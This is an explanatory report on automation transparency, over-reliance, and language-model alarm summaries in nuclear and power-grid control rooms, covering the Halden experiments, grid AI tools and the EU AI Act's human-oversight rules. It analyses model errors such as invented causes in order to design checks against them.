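Operators can question a forecast or a recommendation only if they can see what it is based on. Automation transparency is the principle that they should be able to observe directly what an automatic system is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it is having. Licensed nuclear operators tried displays based on this principle in three simulator experiments at Halden, Norway. The displays helped in the first two, but in the third, operators noticed fewer problems in the plant with the displays than without them.

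### Three experiments at Halden

The laboratory belongs to IFE, a Norwegian energy research institute. Professional crews operate a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant, while researchers watch from a gallery. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the three experiments together.

The first two experiments concerned small automatic devices throughout the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes five types. Interlocks block actions when they would be unsafe. Controllers regulate values such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within operating limits, and protections keep them within safety limits. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. Grids contain similar devices, such as protective relays. On an ordinary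 screen, a pump that an interlock has stopped may look the same as a pump that has broken, though the operator should respond differently to each.

In the third experiment, one automatic system ran the whole plant by carrying out the operating procedures itself. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe the displays and results:

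| | First two experiments | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' task | Run the plant and respond to faults | Monitor the automatic system and step in at faults |
| Added information | Automatic activity beside each component, displays for controllers and programs, verbal and visual messages | Two separate displays with the current step, alerts, planned actions and past activity |
| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
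| Deviations noticed | More | Fewer |
| Goals achieved, such as completing a start-up | More | No difference |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in the second only | No difference |

In the first experiment, the messages identified the equipment that had failed. In the second, some messages also included the reason, and operators reported better situation awareness when they had this explanation. But operators rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, and Van de Merwe and colleagues warn that such ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The faster responses and the extra deviations operators noticed are stronger evidence because they don't depend on self-ratings.

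The first experiment's results are also less certain than the table suggests. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two Halden experiments that are probably the same two. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction, with and without explicit feedback on the automation's activity. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but it pointed to specific changes in the display. The second found a clear effect. If these are the same experiments, the benefit in the first depends on which measure is used, and researchers had already tested the display that worked best on operators and corrected it.

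In the third experiment, in 2009, the automatic system took the reactor from a cold start to 50 percent power and watched for simple deviations, and the crew stepped in when something failed. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the operators were unfamiliar with automation that controlled the whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, which made the effect of transparency harder to isolate.

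Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance did not decline as expected when operators lost track of the plant. This often happens to people who only supervise, so it was a likely explanation for the poor result. Process experts pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track, and the researchers analysed the 17 probable cases they identified from all their data.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the 2009 experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload, because the operators did not report a higher workload. They were not looking at the plant while they read about the automation's next step, which would explain why they noticed fewer deviations and checked less information.

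### What separated the useful displays

The successful displays put much of the information beside the equipment it described, where operators were already looking, while the unsuccessful ones were separate screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues also suspect that it matters how well designers integrate the information into the main displays. But the first two experiments included some dedicated displays too, so location cannot fully explain the difference in results.

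The operators' role also changed. In the first two experiments they were running the plant, and a message about a blocked valve was relevant to their next action. In the third they were watching a system do the work, and most of the information on the displays required no action from them. Since the role, the type of automation and the displays all changed together, nobody can tell from these experiments which change mattered most.

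An AI tool for a control room could resemble either case. Suppose a transformer has an automatic controller that adjusts its voltage. The following invented message belongs beside the transformer on the network diagram:

> VOLTAGE CONTROL STOPPED at 11:20 because its two voltage readings differ by 6%. Adjust by hand.

It names the device, the reason and the action. A separate AI window listing every adjustment the controller had made since midnight would be more transparent in a sense, but it would be more like the display that failed at Halden.

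Hiding the automation can be far worse. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a faulty sensor led flight control software to push the aircraft's nose down. The pilots had no display of what the software was doing, and their operations manual did not mention it. A line of text naming the program and its sensor might have helped them understand what was pushing the nose down. But Skraaning and colleagues also cite electronic stability control in cars, which corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year. A grid operator likewise does not need a message each time the transformer's controller moves one step, but does need one when it reaches its last step or stops.

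### Average effects in other experiments

Van de Merwe and colleagues started with 1,714 search results and found 17 experiments that met their criteria. More than half concerned military tasks, mostly with uncrewed vehicles, and only the Halden work involved a nuclear plant. Nine measured situation awareness. Some found that transparency improved it, others found no effect, and none found a decline. Only two experiments found a higher workload, in one case apparently because participants had more text to read.

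The benefits were most consistent when people responded to an automatic system's proposals or supervised it and could intervene, and weaker when people only monitored it. The Halden results fit this pattern only partly, because the crews in the third experiment could intervene.

Few participants were specialists. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts. Four used people the review counts as experts, but in two of those they were car drivers. The only professionals in the sample were the Halden operators and one group of airline pilots.

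*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. In that analysis, transparency had a large effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium effect on their speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. By the usual convention, a large effect means that the average person with the transparent system does better than about 79 percent of people without it, and a medium effect means better than about 69 percent.

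The gain in speed may not apply to every kind of information. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 professional navigators to interpret information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, but they needed longer to understand the situation when the display included the system's reasoning. A navigator or grid operator with half an hour to decide has time for this, but one with a minute may not.

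Letting operators choose how much to see may not avoid the problem. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in a task with uncrewed vehicles. More transparency made people more accurate in using the automation, but choosing the level themselves made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. A short alert with further detail on request may still save reading time, but the result suggests that anything operators need to judge the advice should be visible from the start.

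### Plant state, reasons and model weights

Researchers use "explanation" for different things. One is a description of the plant's state, such as "Battery 2 is at 35 percent and supplying 80 MW". Another is the reason for the advice, such as "start the turbine, because the demand cut replaces only half of the battery's output". A third is how much each input influenced the model, such as "charge 60 percent, demand forecast 30 percent, temperature 10 percent".

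The most widely used framework for transparency, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, covers the first two kinds better than the third. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) lists its three levels as the system's goals and proposed actions, the reasoning behind them, and the projected outcomes with their uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues consider the evidence for the model weak, partly because its developers put the same information at different levels in different displays. Two experiments on "level 2 transparency" may therefore have tested different things.

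Measures of influence come from methods for explaining AI. According to Skraaning and colleagues, computer scientists first developed these methods so that other developers could inspect their models, though the field has since turned towards users. A developer can compare the weights across hundreds of cases and notice that a model relies too much on temperature, but an operator with one alert has no obvious way to know whether a battery's charge should have 60 percent of the influence.

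The kinds of explanation differ in which mistakes they can expose. The faults in this table are invented:

| Fault in the advice | Plant state | Reason for the advice | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge reading froze 20 minutes ago | Exposes it if the reading has a time beside it | Probably looks sound | Show that the charge matters, but not that it is old |
| The turbine is out for maintenance | Exposes it if the display includes the turbine | Exposes it if the tool lists its assumptions | Probably look normal |
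| The demand forecast treats a holiday as a working day | Reveals it only once demand differs from the forecast | Exposes it if the tool names the type of day | May reveal it if "working day" has a large weight |
| The tool never considered a demand cut | Does not expose it | Exposes it if the tool lists the options it tested | Do not expose it |

Showing plant state and reasons therefore helps operators catch more mistakes during an event than showing the weights, provided the display includes the time of each reading and the assumptions. The weights are more useful to the engineers who maintain the tool. The bars that Goodwin and colleagues recommended for AEMO, which show each input's influence, might still help operators find the most important input, but showing the date of that input would help them more.

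This ranking is based on reasoning about the faults. None of the experiments described here gave operators all three kinds of explanation for the same wrong advice and counted how often operators caught the mistake with each.

### How explanations affect over-reliance

An explanation can give an operator a fact to check, or it can make the advice sound well founded and discourage checking. The meta-analysis is compatible with both, because greater dependence raises accuracy whenever the advice is usually right. Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad:

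| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 70 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Bad advice rejected | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76 | 90 |

In this invented case, the explanation succeeds by the usual measure because the operator makes 14 more correct decisions. But the operator also accepts eight bad recommendations instead of four. If one of the four extra bad recommendations splits a substation at the wrong moment, the harm could outweigh the benefit of accepting 18 more good ones. An experiment on over-reliance therefore has to include wrong advice and report the acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations separately.

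Some experiments have found that transparency helps people use automation more accurately. In one that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants judged an automatic system's plans for defending a base with uncrewed vehicles. With more transparency, they accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the incorrect ones. A similar experiment also found more correct responses. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that novices managing simulated vehicles were more accurate with transparency too.

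However, the tasks in the experiments on uncrewed vehicles suit explanations particularly well. In one experiment, participants compared two plans on how long a vehicle needed to reach an area, how long it would search and how much fuel it would use. Showing those three figures gives people almost everything they need to find a mistake. A grid recommendation may depend on thousands of power flows, so an operator can't check a sentence such as "this plan gives the lowest overall risk" in the same way.

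*Transparent Automated Advice* cites some studies in which transparency brought no benefit, and others in which people used the advice less accurately because they became biased towards agreeing with it. It still concludes that transparency typically improves accuracy, so these results appear to be less common.

Pharmer and colleagues tested an imperfect decision aid in a simplified task of avoiding collisions between ships. In their first experiment, they told some participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. Those participants followed the aid more often and performed better. The explanation seems to have corrected under-reliance, because people had been rejecting advice that was mostly worth taking. The improvement doesn't show that participants got better at spotting wrong advice, and following a less reliable aid more often could have hurt their performance.

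The evidence from experts is thinner. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites the Halden experiments among studies in which experts generally performed better with transparency, but this is true of only the first two Halden experiments. Its more useful observation is that experts in realistic simulators often supervise or monitor automation rather than judge isolated proposals one after another. The Halden malfunctions tested whether operators noticed that automation had gone wrong, which is close to catching bad advice but does not involve a persuasive recommendation. The Turin experiment included such recommendations, but its participants were mostly students, and it could not measure whether they would accept wrong ones.

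*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes newer Halden studies that come closer to this problem. Operators work alone with automation that fails in ways that are hard to see. For example, it may continue toward its goals without detecting a fault in the plant, or it may mask the fault's effects. The studies are meant to find out how such failures affect operators and what kinds of support help.

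For now, the best-supported choice is an explanation that contains something the operator can verify quickly. This invented line could accompany the recommendation to start the gas turbine:

> This plan assumes that Turbine 1 is available. Its status was last confirmed at 06:00.

An operator who knows that a crew began work on the turbine at nine would reject the plan immediately. An operator who doesn't know could phone the power station to check. The message "Turbine 1 is the most effective option" would take as long to read but give operators nothing to check.

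### Confidence figures

Many tools also attach a confidence figure to their advice. The figure is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that about 90 of every 100 recommendations marked "90 percent" are correct. If only 75 are correct, the tool is overconfident.

Engineers can check whether a tool's stated certainty is accurate by recording its recommendations and their outcomes, but serious events on a grid are rare. Suppose a tool marks 20 recommendations a year as 90 percent certain and 16 prove correct, instead of the expected 18. Even if the 90 percent figure were accurate, the tool would get 16 or fewer right about 13 percent of the time by chance, so a year's record could not settle whether the figure was too high. Recommendations that the operator rejected would also be hard to score, because nobody would know whether they would have worked. Simulations can supply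 more cases, though they may share the tool's mistaken assumptions.

The two experiments here that tested confidence displays found little benefit. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, showing confidence estimates beside the aid's recommendations did not help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, confidence figures made no overall difference to any outcome, although participants paid attention to them. When the figure was lower, participants rejected more of the wrong advice but accepted less of the correct advice, took longer to decide and reported a higher workload.

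So a low figure made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell good advice from bad. If a calibrated tool marks 20 recommendations "60 percent", 12 are right and eight are wrong. An operator who rejects all 20 avoids eight mistakes but misses 12 good actions. Whether that is sensible depends on how serious each mistake is and how well the operator would do without the tool, and the figure doesn't measure either.

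A low figure would be more useful if shown with its cause, as Marot, Rozier and colleagues proposed. The operator also needs to know what the percentage refers to. It could be the chance that the battery lasts until 15:27, that the turbine starts on time, or that the recommended plan is the best one available, and these chances could all differ at the same moment.

### After months of use

This evidence comes mainly from people who used a system briefly. In the third Halden experiment, unfamiliarity may have made the results worse than they would be in practice, because operators with more experience of the extra displays might learn which parts to ignore. But experience could also make over-reliance worse, because an operator who has seen 200 correct recommendations has less reason to check the next one than a participant on the first day.

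Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effects that build up over time. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, most of them in medicine, and only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour during the trial. Their definitions are easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose control room operators make these percentages of correct decisions in the same month:

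| Operators | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never used the tool | 80% |
| Use it for the first time | 88% |
| Have used it for six months and still have it | 84% |
| Have used it for six months and have just lost it | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term users and first-time users, here −4 points. Together they make up the global effect:

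global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 8 − 4 = 4 points

The skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it, is −6 points in this example. A single session can measure only the first of these effects, so it would make the tool look twice as useful as it is after six months and would miss the loss of skill. That loss matters most when the AI fails and the fallback status assigns the job to a person.

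Wang and Baiocchi consider whether people gradually get better at judging when to trust a tool, accept more and more of its advice, or start to ignore its alerts. They propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times.

Such a trial would be difficult in a control room. TenneT had eight senior operators using GridOptions, so each group would contain only one or two people. The method also assumes that one person's decisions don't depend on whether a colleague has the tool, which is unrealistic for operators who sit side by side and discuss what they see. A grid company could more easily bring its operators into the simulator before the tool arrives and every few months afterwards. Each visit could include one scenario without the tool and another in which the tool gives wrong advice and a convincing reason for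 it.

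## Alarm summaries written by language models: tools from EPRI and a US national laboratory

A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can turn a list of alarms into a readable explanation even when the list doesn't contain enough information to support one. EPRI and a US national laboratory have each built a tool that applies language models to grid alarms, and EPRI had earlier tried the idea with AEMO in Australia. There appears to be no published trial in which operators used any of these tools to handle an event.

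### The three projects and their stage of use

EPRI's aLLarMa answers plain-English questions about alarms and the network, such as which alarms keep switching on and off. It shows the answer as a diagram and a table, next to an explanation from the language model. Users can choose a short explanation for experts or a longer one for novices. EPRI (2026) presented the tool in a March webinar, along with a free demonstration website and a new feature called "Basic Suggested Actions". The presentation gave no accuracy figures and named no control room that uses the tool live. In *aLLarMa*, Shah, Kelly and Tang publish a benchmark of retrieval and modification tasks, with the raw logs behind its scores. Such a benchmark can test whether the software returns the right records, but not whether operators who read the explanation make better decisions.

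The SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT) is a dashboard from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). It is part of eGridGPT, a project that combines language models with grid simulations. Alarm floods are one reason for the project. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) estimates that transmission operators could face more than 100,000 alarms a day in an emergency like the 2021 Texas winter storm, compared with about 1,000 normally. The estimate is based on the number of components in the network, not a count of actual alarms.

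*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) shows SEA-IT combining alarms with operating instructions and simulations, and displaying a priority and a time to act. In a June 2026 presentation, *Control Room of the Future: AI Meets Digital Twin*, the project's engineering lead, Seong Choi, says it runs on local computers. Choi lists obstacles to adoption, including confidential grid data that developers cannot use for training and extreme events that the AI was not trained on, but gives no test results. The project's founding report, *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), contains one test, in which a language model took about a minute to match equipment names between two models of the same grid, a job that takes staff several weeks. This is useful, but it is little evidence that the tool can explain alarms.

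Two of the three tasks in the Australian project concerned alarms (Kelly, 2024, *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*). One was to sort real AEMO alarms into events, and the other was to answer questions about artificial alarms.

| Tool | Latest known stage | Accuracy evidence | Operator trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| aLLarMa | Public demonstration, 2026 | Benchmark with public logs | None known |
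| SEA-IT | Laboratory dashboard, 2026 | None known | None known |
| Australian event detection | Tested on AEMO's systems, not live, 2024 | About 93% on 82 alarm records | None known |
| Australian question tool | Prototype on artificial alarms, 2024 | A few correct examples, no score | None known |

Language models may be closer to routine use in power stations than in grid control rooms. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) is about an assistant for plants whose computers have no outside connection. Grid control rooms have a similar restriction because NERC's security rules currently allow no cloud services, according to Kroposki. aLLarMa and eGridGPT can both run models on a company's own computers.

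### From an alarm list to a summary

A summary tool must first select the relevant alarms. AEMO's systems recorded 8.8 million alarm entries in two months of 2023, or about 100 a minute, though most were notices about communications and computer systems. Kelly's team applied the control room's own filters, then looked for bursts of alarms that might mark an incident. This didn't work well because some major incidents produced only a few alarms. The team instead started from incidents that operators had logged and labelled alarms from the same substations up to 30 minutes before or after each one. That method produces training examples, but a live tool has to detect an incident before anyone has logged it.

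The next step is to group the alarms. The Australian program used a small neural network to classify each alarm as part of an event or not, based on its substation, category, priority, equipment and on/off state. It classified about 93 percent of the 82 test records correctly, with about six mistakes. However, only 16 of those records belonged to an event, so labeling every record as unrelated to an event would have been right 80 percent of the time. If all six mistakes were missed event alarms, the network found only ten of the 16. Kelly acknowledges that the sample was small.

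A language model could do the grouping itself, but it may group the same alarms slightly differently from one run to the next. OpenNMS, which makes software for monitoring computer networks, warns of this in its experimental language-model feature and keeps a conventional method as the default. In a control room, two operators could see different accounts of one event unless the tool saved a single version for both.

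Timing alone is a weak reason to group alarms, because two unrelated faults can occur in the same second. A grid model adds information about which pieces of equipment are connected. The Australian team mapped the grid by geographic distance but did not connect the map to the neural network. Distance is also a poor substitute for electrical connections, since two nearby substations may be on separate lines.

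Information about how equipment is connected matters most when the failed equipment sends no alarm. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) tested this with simulated telecommunications faults, some of which began with a power loss that stopped an entire site from sending alarms. Neither of the two language-model methods identified the site in any of these cases. Two programs that traced connections from the devices still sending alarms identified it in 100 and 83 percent of these cases. A substation that has lost both its power and its data link would pose the same problem for a grid tool.

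The tool can then look for a similar past event. The Australian program turns each alarm into a list of numbers and calculates the distance between the new list, x, and an old one, y:

distance = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the distance is the sum of the differences. For example, two alarms that match except for priorities of 1 and 3 would be 2 apart. A distance of zero means the recorded features are identical, but the causes may still differ. A breaker that opened for planned maintenance can look exactly like one that opened because of a fault, so the Australian display marks events linked to planned outages.

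In the Australian prototype, the language model turned the operator's question into a database query, then put the matching records into a sentence. The team used artificial alarms because AEMO's rules prohibited using language models on its data. The prototype correctly listed the substations and devices in the data, but only because the developers had prepared queries for such questions. Kelly warns that freely worded questions would not have produced accurate results.

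### Twelve alarms and three sentences

The line trip in the AEMO section can serve as an example. Suppose Line 7 runs between West and East substations, and its trip produces these invented alarms:

| No. | Time | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | West: Line 7 relay operated |
| 2 | 10:02:11 | East: Line 7 relay operated |
| 3 | 10:02:11 | West: Line 7 breaker open |
| 4 | 10:02:12 | East: Line 7 breaker open |
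| 5 | 10:02:12 | Line 7: no voltage |
| 6 | 10:02:12 | West: fault recorder started |
| 7 | 10:02:12 | East: fault recorder started |
| 8 | 10:02:13 | East: low voltage |
| 9 | 10:02:14 | East: relay battery charger failed |
| 10 | 10:02:17 | Line 7: automatic reclosing blocked |
| 11 | 10:02:20 | Line 8: loading above 80% |
| 12 | 10:02:41 | East: transformer voltage control operated |

A language model with access to these alarms, the current measurements and a power-flow program might write:

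> Line 7 tripped at 10:02 after a lightning strike and has not reclosed. The trip caused the other alarms. Line 8 is at 82% of its limit, and if it also trips, Line 9 will carry 108% of its limit.

All three sentences sound equally certain, but they rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Statement | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Line 7 tripped at 10:02 and has not reclosed | Measured | Relay and breaker signals |
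| Line 8 is at 82% | Measured | A power reading divided by the stored limit |
| Line 9 would carry 108% | Calculated | A power-flow program with Line 8 removed |
| The other alarms are consequences | Inferred | Their timing and the network connections |
| Lightning caused the trip | Merely generated | Nothing in the inputs |

The display could mark these differences, for instance by showing "calculated 10:03" beside the 108 percent. It should not show generated statements that have no basis.

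### An invented cause and a missing alarm

Lightning causes many line trips, so a language model can easily add it to a summary of a trip. Giving the model records of similar past events may make this more likely. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a tool for cloud computing that gives its language model old incident tickets so that the summary can include a likely explanation and a remedy. If the closest match to the Line 7 trip is one caused by lightning last summer, the model could include lightning as the cause in today's summary.

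The mistake matters because lightning faults often clear by themselves. An operator who believes that lightning struck Line 7 may be more willing to switch it back on when a tree is actually lying across the wires. If no sensor, weather record or crew has established the cause, the summary should list the cause as unknown. It could still mention the past event separately, as in "A similar trip on 3 July followed lightning."

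The second sentence of the summary hides a different problem, with the battery charger at East substation. The voltage dip probably did trip the charger, so the tool was right to include alarm 9 in the group. But someone may need to restart the charger, and if nobody does, the battery will eventually run down and the substation's relays could stop working. An operator told that the other alarms are only consequences has no reason to check the charger.

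An ordinary program can check that the groups account for all 12 alarms, but this summary would pass that check. The tool also needs a rule, written by engineers, that any alarm with its own required action always appears by name. The rule depends on alarm rationalisation, which many utilities have yet to finish.

### A wrong number and an impossible remedy

In a sample eGridGPT display that NREL (2025) presented, a user asks how much the flow on a transmission path can increase. The answer says it "can increase to 1,224 MW from 2,453 MW", with a rating of 3,675 MW. It should say "by" instead of "to", and the correct figure is 1,222 MW, the difference between the path's rating and its present flow. An operator would probably notice that an increase from 2,453 to 1,224 MW makes no sense. A more plausible error, such as giving the headroom for a neighbouring path, would be harder to catch.

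Giving a language model the operating rules in writing may not prevent such errors. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) warns that when a model receives raw grid measurements as text, its answers can depend on how the numbers are formatted and deviate from the rules.

Advice can also conflict with the physics of the grid. An operator can change the routes or the generation, but cannot move power from one chosen line to another. For the Line 7 trip, a model might still suggest "move 30 MW from Line 8 to Line 10", which sounds reasonable. A power-flow program would test a specific action, such as opening a busbar coupler, and might show that it overloads another line.

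The eGridGPT design includes this test. Choi and colleagues describe a workflow in which software simulates the AI's suggestions before showing them to the operator. The operator can then add a complication, such as a communications failure, and the software simulates the suggestions again. It removes those that would cause serious disruption, and the operator makes the final decision. The sequence is sensible, but the report describes a plan and does not test the workflow on operating decisions. A simulation also cannot detect a danger that its model leaves out, such as a crew working on the line.

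### Keeping numbers out of the model's hands

The best measurements of a remedy come from a separate project on the Greek grid. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) put a conventional program between the language model and the grid data. The model chooses which approved tool to run, such as a power-flow calculation for a given hour. The program runs the tool and gives the model a short list of numbered facts, each with its value, unit, time and source.

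The model then writes its answer with fact numbers in place of figures. In the example above, it might write "Line 9 will carry F3", and the program would replace F3 with "108% of its limit". If the model writes a figure itself, the program withholds the answer and displays the tool's results instead. If the simulation fails, the operator sees that the assessment is unavailable rather than a reassuring count of zero violations.

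Mylonas and colleagues ran their benchmark with and without the conventional program, using the same language model. With the program, every number in all 199 answers came from a tool or from the request. Without it, this was true of 107 of 273 answers (39 percent), and the model invented values in all 30 runs where the requested data did not exist. These figures compare two whole systems. When the researchers switched off only the two stages that handle numbers, unsupported quantities appeared in 9 of 132 runs.

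The model can report a real value that is not the one the user asked for. In the main test, it chose the wrong data or settings in 11 of 310 routine runs. For example, it retrieved the solar forecast when the user wanted wind, or simulated the neighbouring hour. The display includes the name and time of each value, so an operator could notice the error. The team's next study will examine whether operators do notice, using a control room simulation that compares the assistant with ordinary dashboards.

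The calculation itself may also be poor, even when the program copies its results correctly. The Greek model has 35 buses, or connection points, and divides the country's measured demand equally among 20 loads. This is adequate for testing whether the program displays numbers unchanged, but not for deciding whether a real line will overload.

The larger gap is in the commentary, which the language model still writes even though the program controls the numbers. "After a lightning strike" contains no number, so it could pass this check. EPRI's presentation says aLLarMa's guardrails are designed to "eliminate hallucinations", but its published material does not support so strong a claim. Keeping operational data separate from the language model can protect the data, but the model still explains the results and can invent a cause. Mylonas and colleagues found no description of enforced limits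 in an earlier paper on aLLarMa, though they note that this does not mean the tool lacks them.

Links to the source alarms would help operators check the summary. Clicking on "has not reclosed" could highlight alarms 3, 4 and 10, while clicking on "lightning strike" would highlight nothing. A program could reject any statement without a link, but it would also have to check that the linked alarm supports the statement. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish explanations that provide testable evidence from stories that only justify a result afterwards.

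Some tools also keep the database query that produced an answer. PNNL's *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026), which concerns heatwaves and cold spells, turns plain-language questions into queries that people can audit. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring* (2026) does the same for a local network with a battery, and limits the queries to reading data. An engineer can inspect such a query the next day, but an operator in the middle of an event will find the alarms themselves easier to check, so the original list should stay on the screen beside the summary.

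### Free text or fixed fields

A template avoids many of these problems by giving each kind of information its own place. Ordinary software could fill in this one for the Line 7 trip:

> **CONDITION:** Line 7 out since 10:02. Reclosing blocked.
> **CAUSE:** Unknown.
> **NEXT RISK:** Line 9 at 108% if Line 8 trips (calculated 10:03).
> **TIME LEFT TO ACT:** Not calculated.
> **ALSO NEEDS ACTION:** Relay battery charger failed at East.
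> **SOURCE:** 12 alarms (open list).

The template makes missing information obvious. The three-sentence summary also omitted the time left to act, but nothing in it drew attention to the gap. Operators can also learn where each field is in the template and go straight to the one they need.

Free text can also be ambiguous. One sample message in Kroposki's presentation of SEA-IT reads "Many substations' lines are down. No measurement coming in." The "lines" could be power lines or data links. The suggested action, restarting the link, fits data links, but an operator who assumed power lines might start preparing for a blackout. Separate fields for "power lines out" and "data links lost" would remove the ambiguity. The same sample offers a yes/no choice for rerunning a power-flow calculation and another for changing the output of power stations. The message should make clear that only the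 second affects the grid.

Speed is another reason to use a template for urgent messages, because software that fills in fixed fields does not have to wait for a language model. In the Greek tests, half of the answers took more than 1.9 seconds with one user. With eight users, half took more than 6.9 seconds and one in 20 took longer than about 12 seconds. A few seconds rarely matter to someone reviewing yesterday's alarms, but a language model could fall behind when several people consult it during an alarm flood.

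The case for free text is that engineers cannot foresee every event. For example, a relay battery might fail an hour before a line fault, forcing breakers further away to disconnect a much larger area. That sequence would explain the size of the outage, but a template might have no field for it. A language model that identified the connection could save the operator a long search. It could also answer follow-up questions that a template cannot, such as when the charger at East last failed.

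A control room could show the template first and offer the language model's account on request, labelled as unconfirmed. No published experiment has compared the two formats with grid operators, so this preference is based on the errors described above and the value of speed. The template would also need testing, because a wrong entry in a template field may look even more official than a wrong sentence.

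## Who must approve: European law and North American grid rules

The template for the Line 7 trip has no field for approval. Software could not fill one in from the alarms, because the law and the grid company's procedures determine who must approve an action. The European Union's AI Act regulates the tool, while North American grid rules regulate the operators and the companies that employ them. Neither covers what an AI tool should do when the approver doesn't answer.

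### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. One of these duties is human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

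- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action. It requires confirmation by two people, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A tool that starts a gas turbine unless somebody objects could therefore comply, provided that the operator understands the tool and can stop it. The article also does not set a deadline for a decision or specify what should happen if nobody responds.

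The requirement to halt in a safe state can be hard to meet on a grid. Suppose an AI needs two switching steps to split a substation, and the operator presses "stop" after the first. If the AI halts there, it leaves the substation in an arrangement that nobody has studied. The button's label should therefore show whether the AI will finish the sequence, reverse it or stop partway.

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a grid company could not comply by naming a junior employee who has no power to refuse.

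### When AI in electricity supply is high-risk

The Act covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The lawmakers' reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, is that a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale. But a system is high-risk only if it meets all of several conditions, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a narrow gateway. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, one condition in the Commission's draft guidelines is that the company using the AI must be one that a member state has identified as a critical entity.

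*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

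The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows how difficult it is to apply this test to a control room:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check |
| Cameras, radar and drone control that directly protect a site | Warning the control centre of a likely outage, so that an operator can switch loads |
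| | Forecasting demand or grid imbalances |

The first row nearly contradicts itself, since an operator who checks an anomaly is usually making a decision about grid stability. The draft treats the outage warning as low-risk partly because a false warning does not cause an outage, but this leaves out missed warnings. An operator who relies on the tool may assume the grid is healthy when no warning appears, as FirstEnergy's operators did with their alarms.

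Article 14 might or might not apply to the battery tool from the opening example. If the tool only advises, and automatic load shedding works independently of it, a company could argue that it resembles the outage warning. That argument would be much weaker if the tool started the turbine itself. Many tools in this field only advise, so Article 14 may not apply to them. Before the new definition took effect, the Florence School of Regulation noted frequent complaints that the category was too narrow.

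### The timetable after the 2026 changes

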